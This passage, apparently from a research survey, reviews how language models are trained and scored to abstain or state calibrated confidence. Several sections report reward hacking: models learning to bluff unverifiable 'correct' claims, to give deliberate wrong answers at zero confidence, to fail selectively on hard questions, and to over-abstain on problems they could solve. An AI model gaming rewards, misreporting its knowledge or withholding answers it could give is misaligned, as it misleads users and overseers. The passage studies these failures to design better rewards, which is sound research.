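| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they were given the rule, and better still with the check. Claude Opus 4.5 also adjusted in the other direction, with its accuracy rising from 37% to 46% when the question asked for a best guess.

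The researchers report that the check helps at every penalty under an open rubric, including a penalty of zero. At zero, however, abstaining has no benefit, so they replaced the check with a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The penalty alone also explains some of the improvement, because when each error lost a point, the check raised every model's score even if the question didn't state the rule.

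With penalties of 3 and 9 points (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. In almost every case they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

When a question tells a model to abstain below a certain confidence threshold, the model could abstain more often simply because the question mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, designed experiments to distinguish this from following the threshold. To follow it, a model has to treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

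Moon tested twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of training. With Kalai and colleagues' wording and a threshold of $t = 0.75$, all twelve scored below a model that always abstains. Moon then varied the instructions on 500 questions while keeping the same threshold.

| Instructions | Average share of abstentions |
|---|---|
| The original wording | 20% |
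| Two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| The rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| The original wording, plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, without any threshold | 55% |
| The original wording, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the line that allows only an answer or "I abstain", raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of abstentions by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, it lowered the share by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

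Some decisions didn't fit any stable credence. If a model declines a question at $t = 0.5$, its credence must be 0.5 or less, so it should also decline at 0.9. On average the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions, and one model broke it on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, so these reversals rule out only a credence that stays the same across thresholds.

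The nearly constant rate of abstention has a more charitable explanation. A model with a credence below 0.5 in almost all of its answers would abstain on those questions at every threshold tested. One OLMo 3 model abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and when Moon made it answer those 483, it got only 32% right. Abstaining was therefore often sensible, but it also withheld some correct answers.

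Moon also tried supplying the probability. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, stated that this answer had, say, a 70% chance of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give the answer at $t = 0.5$ and abstain at 0.9. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But the same change in threshold raised its abstentions by only 3.4 points on questions where it had to judge its own chances. It could partly apply the rule to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

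Moon didn't test frontier models, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, Moon's results are a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as evidence that a model can predict its own errors.

### Training models on the penalty

Models may ignore the threshold because nobody has trained them to use it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with the reward above: $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

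A preliminary experiment compared models trained with this reward to models trained with one that counts only right answers, scoring both with the penalty. On TriviaQA, the models trained with the penalty scored 0.034 on average, against −0.133 for those trained on correctness alone. This supports the claim that rewards that don't penalize errors encourage guessing, at least when developers use them directly in training.

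The main experiment varied how training used the threshold, with three runs of each variant. The researchers trained the model at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Before training, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Afterwards, it answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of its answers were wrong. Its average score rose from −0.141 to between −0.027 and 0.009, so training removed most of the harmful guessing but left the model scoring little better than one that never answers.

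The model showed no sign of having learned to use the threshold stated in the question. Raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions it answered by 2.0 points. In a control where the training penalty stayed the same whatever threshold the question stated, the share fell by 2.2 points.

Terven and colleagues suggest a possible reason, based on how reinforcement learning uses rewards. Their method samples several responses to a question and compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Suppose a group contains five right answers and three wrong ones. At a threshold of $t = 0.5$, a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns −0.5. At $t = 0.9$, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. In both cases, a right answer scores 0.43 above the average of the other seven responses, and a wrong one scores 0.71 below it. Changing the threshold shifts every reward in the group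 by the same amount, so the comparison cancels the shift.

The threshold matters only if the group includes an abstention. If we replace one of the wrong answers with "I don't know", the abstention gets −0.21 at $t = 0.5$ and +0.19 at $t = 0.9$. Training therefore discourages abstaining at the lower threshold and encourages it at the higher one. This is appropriate because five of the seven remaining answers are correct, a share between the two thresholds. A model that rarely abstains during training seldom receives this signal. The researchers don't claim that this explains their results, and with only three runs per variant, they could have missed a moderate benefit.

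Moon instead trained an OLMo 3 model on examples whose target was to answer only when a recalibrated readout exceeded the threshold. Trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But its abstention depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked for a short reply, it answered 93% of questions even at 0.75.

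### Leaving the decision to a separate program

We can also let the model answer every question and use a separate program to select which answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded $t$. They compared this selector with a simpler filter based on the untrained model's true-or-false readout. They calibrated both estimates on TriviaQA. The results are averaged over the two test thresholds.

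| Questions | Method | Share answered | Wrong among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Readout filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Readout filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers with fewer errors. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, it improved on the filter but still scored lower than always abstaining would have.

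Part of that shortfall comes from grading errors. The grading program accepted only exact matches with a list, and a partial human review found 40 correct answers marked wrong. After those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether it is positive or negative. Grading mistakes like these matter more when errors carry a penalty, because the model learns to withhold correct answers if they are penalized.

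Moon tested a simpler version, with a recalibrated readout and no further training. It answered 46% of questions at $t = 0.5$ (71% of those correctly), 17% at 0.75 (82%) and 4% at 0.9 (89%). But when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, its score at $t = 0.75$ was worse than if it had never answered. In both studies, a threshold that worked on familiar questions became unreliable on new ones.

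Both methods do well on a score for acts by first estimating a probability. Terven and colleagues trained their selector with the logarithmic score, so their best result came from scoring something like a credence and then applying the threshold to it. The comparison was uneven because the selector and the reinforcement learning used different training data, but it suggests that learning to estimate a probability may be easier than learning from rewards for acts alone when to abstain.

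### When training produces bluffing

A reward for acts can also teach a model to misreport something that is still represented in its activations. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study the effects of rewarding claims that nobody can check. Suppose a model has to judge whether a computer program is correct. A test can confirm a reported bug if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm that the program is correct, because tests only reveal faults.

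Suppose a model gets a reward of $b$ for calling a program correct, a claim that is not checked, and $r$ for a bug report that passes the check. If the program has a bug, the model can bluff by calling it correct and always get $b$, or it can honestly look for a failing input and get $r$ only if it finds one, which happens with probability $p$. Bluffing has the higher expected reward when $b > pr$. For example, with $r = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, the model does better by bluffing if $b = 0.8$. The arithmetic is the same as for abstaining, except that the guaranteed reward is now for a false statement.

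Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mainly on logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the model for claiming that the conclusion follows, even when it gave no valid proof. When $pr$ was greater than $b$, no run ended in bluffing. When $pr$ was well below $b$, the models learned to claim that almost every conclusion follows.

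Just below the break-even point, the outcome depended on whether training improved the honest attempts fast enough. The researchers compared runs in which a program checked the attempts with runs that rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate. In nine matched pairs below break-even, five of the checked runs ended mostly honest, while all nine random runs ended in bluffing. A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. When the reward for bug reports was three times the break-even level, two models trained on code called about half of the correct programs buggy.

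The researchers tested whether the bluffing models' activations still distinguished derivable conclusions from underivable ones, using a probe they had trained on activations before reinforcement learning began. In ten collapsed models whose answers had become useless, the probe still scored derivable conclusions higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

The probe's scores for underivable conclusions had risen so much that its original cutoff classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable. A developer would need fresh labelled examples to set a new cutoff. The result comes from one kind of puzzle and one small model, and a successful probe isn't enough to establish that a model holds a belief. But the result does show that we can't infer from false answers alone that the information is missing from the model.

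### Over-abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with "I don't know" as the safe option. The model solved about 70% of the problems before training. After two runs with a penalty equivalent to $t = 0.9$, it answered at most 3% of problems. In a single run with a penalty equivalent to $t = 0.75$, it kept answering.

At $t = 0.9$, an ideal model would still answer the problems on which it is more than 90% likely to be right, and a model that solves 70% of school problems presumably has many of those. The logic puzzles suggest how the collapse might happen. Before training, a change made in response to one puzzle shifted the model's verdict on all the others by nearly the same amount. If learning to say "I don't know" on one problem affects the others similarly, penalties on hard problems would also stop the model from answering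 easy ones.

Models can abstain too often even at low thresholds. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructions set the threshold at 10%.

High thresholds also make a useful model hard to distinguish from a useless one. In Moon's experiments, a perfect selector that showed only right answers would have scored 0.237 at $t = 0.5$ but 0.047 at $t = 0.9$, while a model that never answered would have scored 0. We can widen that gap by making a right answer worth 1 at every threshold, but an error at $t = 0.9$ then loses 9 points, so a few mistakes can outweigh many right answers. Reporting the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers alongside the score therefore helps.

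### Who sets the threshold

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that any threshold between 0 and 1 is consistent with this ranking. They contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. Overstating the lift's capacity is also more dangerous than understating it, and a single penalty for every wrong answer does not reflect that difference.

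An open rubric lets whoever writes the question choose the threshold. This works for a benchmark, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state one in ordinary use. A model would then have to judge the stakes from context, and a test that states them can't measure that ability.

A developer can train in a default threshold instead, but the same default won't suit everyone. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in A. The right threshold might be 0.25 for someone settling a bet with a friend, in which case the model should answer, and 0.75 for a historian about to publish, in which case it should abstain.

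| Default threshold | What the model does | Value to the friend | Value to the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Answers "A" | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | Abstains | 0 | 0 |

Either default would suit only one of them. The historian could ask for a threshold of 0.75, but this would help only if the model followed it, and Moon's small models mostly didn't. If the model wrote "A, and I am 60% sure", each person could apply their own threshold, as long as the 60% was accurate.

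## Scoring a probability that the model states

If a model states a probability with its answer, the question doesn't need to include a threshold. Suppose the model writes "A" with a confidence of $q$, and a program shows the answer only when $q$ is above the reader's threshold $t$. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to reward $q$ when the developer doesn't know $t$.

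### From thresholds to a scoring rule

Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the threshold rule, an answer that the program shows earns $c - t$, and one that it withholds earns 0. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average reward is

$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = qc - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2.$$

Doubling this gives $2qc - q^2$. Since $c$ is either 1 or 0, $c^2$ equals $c$, and so

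$$c - (q-c)^2 = c - q^2 + 2qc - c^2 = 2qc - q^2.$$

The averaged reward is therefore one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence $q$. With $q = 0.6$, a right answer gets 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one gets −0.36.

The derivation also shows why a model can't gain from this reward by answering badly on purpose. Suppose the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ honestly. Its expected reward is $p - t$ at each threshold $t$ below $p$, and 0 at each threshold above. Raising $p$ never lowers the expected reward at any threshold, so an answer that is more likely to be right always does at least as well on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0 is withheld at every threshold, so its reward is 0.

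Different assumptions about readers lead to different scoring rules. Wu and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic score with its extremes cut off. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that, under mild mathematical conditions, no weighting of the thresholds lets a model score higher by making deliberate errors.

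Wu and colleagues first tried the direct approach, training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a random threshold stated in each prompt. Like the models that Moon and Terven and colleagues tested, it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors were free. Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence and trained it on the averaged reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems.

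| Confidence from | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Model trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Model trained on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| Critic of a correctness-trained model | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 |

The critic in the last row is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, that prediction estimates the chance of success, and here it was better calibrated than the probabilities the model stated.

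Wu and colleagues cite SimpleQA as evidence that calibration is a skill that transfers to subjects the model knows little about, but the results mainly show transfer of the ability to rank answers. The mathematics-trained model got only 5.8% of the factual questions right. Training raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, so its stated probabilities helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But its calibration error was 0.459, which suggests that it gave its answers roughly even odds on average. The researchers point out that this error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but a model that always stated 6% would have had an error near zero.

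### Why the likelier answer earns more

Damani and colleagues had arrived at the same reward by starting from the correctness reward and adding a Brier term. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In the treaty example, a model that answers A with a credence of 0.6 and states $q$ expects

$$0.6(2q-q^2) - 0.4q^2 = 0.36 - (q-0.6)^2.$$

Stating 0.6 earns the most, 0.36. Stating 0.9 would earn 0.27, and stating 1 would earn 0.2. If the model instead answers B and honestly states 0.4, it earns 0.16. In general, an honest report earns $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should give its likelier answer and state its real chance of being right.

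The reward is also higher when the model's stated probabilities distinguish answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. A calibrated model that gives every answer 0.6 averages a reward of 0.36. An equally accurate calibrated model that gives half its answers 0.9 and the other half 0.3 averages 0.45.

These properties depend on the balance between the two terms. The last two columns of the next table give the expected reward for an honest report.

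| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Brier alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Correctness plus logarithm | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | −0.07 | −0.27 |

Under all four rewards, a model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence at or near 0 earns about 0. This strategy beats an honest attempt wherever the table has a negative number. With the Brier score alone, it beats every uncertain attempt, much as Emily gains by denying the child in front of the summerhouse. With the logarithmic term, it beats an honest answer at a credence of 0.6 or 0.5, where the answer at 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An honest answer breaks even at a credence of about 0.65.

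A larger bonus for correct answers doesn't fully repair the logarithmic version. If a right answer earned 5 points instead of 1, an honest answer with one chance in a thousand of being right would still have a slightly negative expected reward. The penalty for a right answer stated with probability $q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so any fixed bonus is too small for some answers. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and a bonus of 1 is enough to cover it.

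### When models learn to fail on purpose

Damani and colleagues built a game to test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. When trained with the Brier term, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic term, it answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy and ECE were both zero, because its answers were always wrong and its stated confidence was always 0.

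The same researchers saw no such collapse on real questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the logarithmic term on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The model still answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* did find it on real questions, in a smaller model. The paper calls a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

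- As the stated confidence rises, right answers earn more and wrong answers earn less.
- Stating the true chance of being right has the best expected reward.
- That best expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

The third condition excludes the loophole. A proper score fails this condition if a wrong answer earns more than a right one at some stated confidence. At $q = 0.1$, the logarithmic version gives −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one, so it fails. At the same confidence, RLCR gives 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

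The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some of the supplied paragraphs removed, and divided the questions by difficulty. The table gives the share answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
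| Correctness plus logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the penalty was twice the Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because under that reward an honest attempt has a negative expected value only when its chance of success is below one half. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this selective failure.

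The theory predicts the incentive better than it predicts how far a model will follow it. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, models trained with both of these rewards ended up giving almost no correct answers at any level. On another, BigMath, doubling the Brier score made hardly any difference. The researchers do not establish what decides the outcome. One likely factor is whether the model happens to give a hopeless answer with very low confidence early in training, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the model has tried.

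Some of the hacking looks much like abstention. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is hardly deceptive. Doubling the Brier score in effect makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5, and the logarithmic term raises that threshold to about 0.65. A developer might want such a threshold, but here the weights in a formula set it, and it is the same for every reader. The threshold also gives the model no reason to keep attempting hard questions that it might learn to solve.

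A small change closes the loophole in practice. When the researchers reduced the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19, a deliberate error received a higher reward than an honest answer only if the honest answer had less than about a 1 in 75 chance of being right. Accuracy then stayed as high as with training on correctness alone. Treating any stated confidence below 1 in 203 as 1 in 203 removes the remaining incentive to make deliberate errors.

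### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then a probability between 0 and 1.

The researchers compared it with a model trained on correctness alone. They measured that model's confidence by asking it for a number, averaging the probabilities of the words in its answer, and training a linear probe on its activations. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier, to read each question and solution and predict whether the answer was right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions, on subjects from trivia to graduate-level science.

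| Confidence from | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-trained, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-trained, word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-trained, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-trained, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
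| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained on correctness gave almost every answer a confidence above 0.9, so its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities it assigned to its words did separate them, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, even though those probabilities were far too high. The model therefore still had this information after correctness training but did not express it in what it wrote.

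On the other sets, RLCR was the best-calibrated method, but its average gap of 0.21 is still large. Averages can also make a bad method look good. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%.

The results were closer in mathematics. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and correctness-only training reached 72.9%, while RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE but a higher AUROC, 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis. But that version's accuracy outside mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, often because it put a random number where the answer should go. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

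Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the correctness-trained model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also tested a reward for acts, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. They then forbade the model to abstain and asked it for a confidence, which had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61. These poor scores aren't surprising, because a threshold reward teaches a model only which side of the threshold an answer falls on. The test was also somewhat unfair, since the model had never been trained to give numbers.

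### Scoring the confidence separately

A developer can also avoid deliberate errors by not letting the score for confidence influence the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer first and treated that answer as fixed. The model then stated a confidence from 0 to 10, and they applied a logarithmic score to that number alone. Training could change how the model rated its answers, but it didn't reward the model for choosing answers that were easier to rate. Because the model had no incentive to fail on purpose, the score needed no bonus for correctness. The researchers only had to cut off the score's extremes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

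A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on TriviaQA, then tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, without further training.

| Confidence from | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, MedQA | ECE, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.586 | 0.346 | 0.508 | 0.448 |
| Trained probe | 0.817 | 0.019 | 0.551 | 0.210 |
| Stated, after training | 0.859 | 0.023 | 0.665 | 0.115 |

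Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% before and after training. The trained model also beat agreement among repeated samples, which had an AUROC of 0.821 and an ECE of 0.113, while generating only a few extra words. On CommonsenseQA, training raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64 but left the ECE at about 0.29. The probe was better calibrated in all four other models, and the gap was wide on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, where the probe's ECE was 0.019 against 0.148.

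Damani and colleagues tried a similar method, starting from the model they had already trained for correctness. They applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the stated confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. When they applied the score to the whole response, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Leaving the answer out of the scoring prevented this collapse but didn't ensure useful confidences. They suspect that correctness training had made the model a poor starting point, which would explain why the Llama model, which had no such training beforehand, did much better.

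*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which trains both parts of a response at once, with a correctness reward for the words of the reasoning and answer and a separate reward for the words of the confidence. By contrast, RLCR applies a single reward to the whole response. Suppose four sampled responses are right and state 0.9, and a fifth is right but states 0.1. Under RLCR, the four receive 0.99 each and the fifth receives 0.19. Since the fifth is below average, training makes all of it less probable, including the reasoning that led to the right answer.

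Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If confident responses are more often correct, making correct responses more common also raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high, and lowering that average makes correct responses rarer. This doesn't contradict the proof that RLCR's best policy is both accurate and calibrated, because the argument is about changes during training rather than the policy training should end with. But the argument treats the model's accuracy as fixed when calculating the pull towards calibration, although a rise in accuracy would itself reduce overconfidence.

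The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B. All three models had to state a confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues present RLCR as reducing accuracy, but on these averages most of the loss comes from having to state a confidence at all, since the correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to. The loss was larger on some tests. RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for correctness-only training and 41.6% for DCPO. On one set of programming tasks the scores were 26.7%, 32.0% and 31.4%, in the same order. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 0.258, so the separation itself seems to improve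 both.

DCPO's reward for confidence is not a proper score. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated number and a target, which is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for that question. Suppose the weights are equal, 60% of the responses are right, and the model can't tell which ones. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is lower for stating 0.8 (0.20) than for stating the honest 0.6 (0.24). The paper's proof that separate training produces calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward used in the experiments.

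The good results show that a reward can work well without being proper. A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones has less room to exaggerate, and the shared part of the target makes the training signal less noisy. Accuracy fell by about two points when the researchers used only the correctness of each answer as the target, and the ECE rose to 0.209 when they used only the shared part.

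### Rewards that favour caution

An ideal optimiser would report the same probability under any strictly proper score. Real training stops short of the optimum, so it also matters how much each kind of mistake lowers the expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* defines a reward as biased towards overconfidence if overstating the true probability always lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount, and as biased towards underconfidence if the reverse holds.

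The Brier term has neither bias. If the model's credence is 0.6, stating either 0.8 or 0.4 lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Another reward in the paper gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is again highest when the model states 0.6, but stating 0.8 lowers it by about 0.077 and stating 0.4 by about 0.038, so a model unsure of its chance of being right does better to err on the low side.

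The researchers ordered eight rewards by how far they lean in each direction and trained three small models on up to four sets of questions. The models' errors generally followed the order of the rewards. Models rewarded for correctness alone were the most overconfident. The exception was one model on DeepMath-103K, where badly formatted responses distorted the results.

However, on the easiest DeepMath-103K problems, a model trained with the cautious reward above got 33.1% right, compared with 51.1% for RLCR and 53.1% for correctness alone. The cautious reward meets all three conditions for being non-hackable, so the lower accuracy can't come from an incentive to fail. This is another sign that a reward with a good optimum can still train a model poorly.

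*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second stated number, the model's confidence $r$ in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ from RLCR's reward when the answer is right, and a multiple of $r^2$ when the answer is wrong. In a Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics, this reduced ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other subjects. Accuracy on mathematics was 56.5%, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for correctness-only training.

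The extra terms make the best report lower than the model's credence. If both multiples were 1, a model with a credence of 0.6 would do best by stating about 0.48 for the answer and 0.29 for the reasoning. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their reports may improve their calibration there. It could also make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

### What an honest report is a report of

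The proofs about these rewards refer to the probability that an answer is right. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has chosen an answer, that answer is either right or wrong. The probability must therefore be relative to what the model can tell from the question and its own work. If it can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right, its best report for every answer is its overall accuracy.

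The stated probability also depends on the grader. Suppose a grading program rejects 5% of right answers because of their wording. A model certain of its answer then scores best by stating 0.95, which correctly predicts the grade but understates the chance that the answer is true.

A proper score rewards a model for accurately predicting how its answer will be graded. That prediction need not express a credence the model had before training. For example, a model could learn that its answers about treaty dates tend to be wrong and state lower probabilities for them, regardless of its internal confidence in each date.

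Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue instead that the model's activations already contained information about whether its answers were true, and that training taught the model to put this information into words. The success of their probe supports the first claim. The best evidence for the second is transfer from trivia to medical questions, where the AUROC rose from about 0.51 to 0.67. A model that had only memorised which trivia topics it gets wrong shouldn't have improved there. But 0.67 is much lower than the 0.86 on trivia, and general signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name in the question, could account for some of the transfer.

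A model that states a probability for its own answer may be judging only the text of its solution, as an outside reader could. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier that received the question and the written solution but not the activations of the model that produced them. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR did better than the classifier on unfamiliar subjects. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model both to solve problems and to state probabilities lets it draw on the representations behind its solutions, but they also suggest that the written analysis or the changes in the model's accuracy during training could explain the result.

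Researchers could test these interpretations by measuring an internal signal before training, then checking whether the probabilities the model states after training follow that signal on questions where it disagrees with the model's usual accuracy. They could also alter the activations that carry the signal and see whether the stated probability changes.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses to each question and added up the confidences for the different answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 1, which was much better than the totals Matta and colleagues found in a model without this training. On other subjects the totals were often higher, because the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

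## Scoring a confidence read from the model's output probabilities

A developer can read a model's confidence from its output probabilities and train that, instead of having the model write a number. Fan and colleagues do this with a method called CREDO (Confidence REaDOut). They compare it with RLCR, which combines correctness and a Brier penalty in one reward, and DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated number separately. All three methods start from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and use the same training questions.

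### What sampling a number costs

Suppose a model's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. When the model samples its confidence, it writes 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half. Its average report is exactly right, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it always wrote 0.6. The extra 0.09 is the variance of the reports. If $\hat q$ is the sampled number, $\bar q$ its average, $v$ its variance and $t$ a fixed target, then

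$$E[(\hat q - t)^2] = (\bar q - t)^2 + v.$$

A model can avoid this extra penalty by always writing the same number after the same response. It could still write different numbers after different responses. Limiting it to tenths would add at most 0.0025 to the expected penalty, because the nearest tenth is never more than 0.05 from the unrounded number.

Fan and colleagues found that their RLCR and DCPO models stated far fewer confidence values than they could have. The stated numbers were as concentrated as if the models had chosen evenly among fewer than ten values, so right and wrong answers often had the same stated confidence. The model already concentrated its answers on a few confidence values before training, so the variance formula doesn't explain this pattern.

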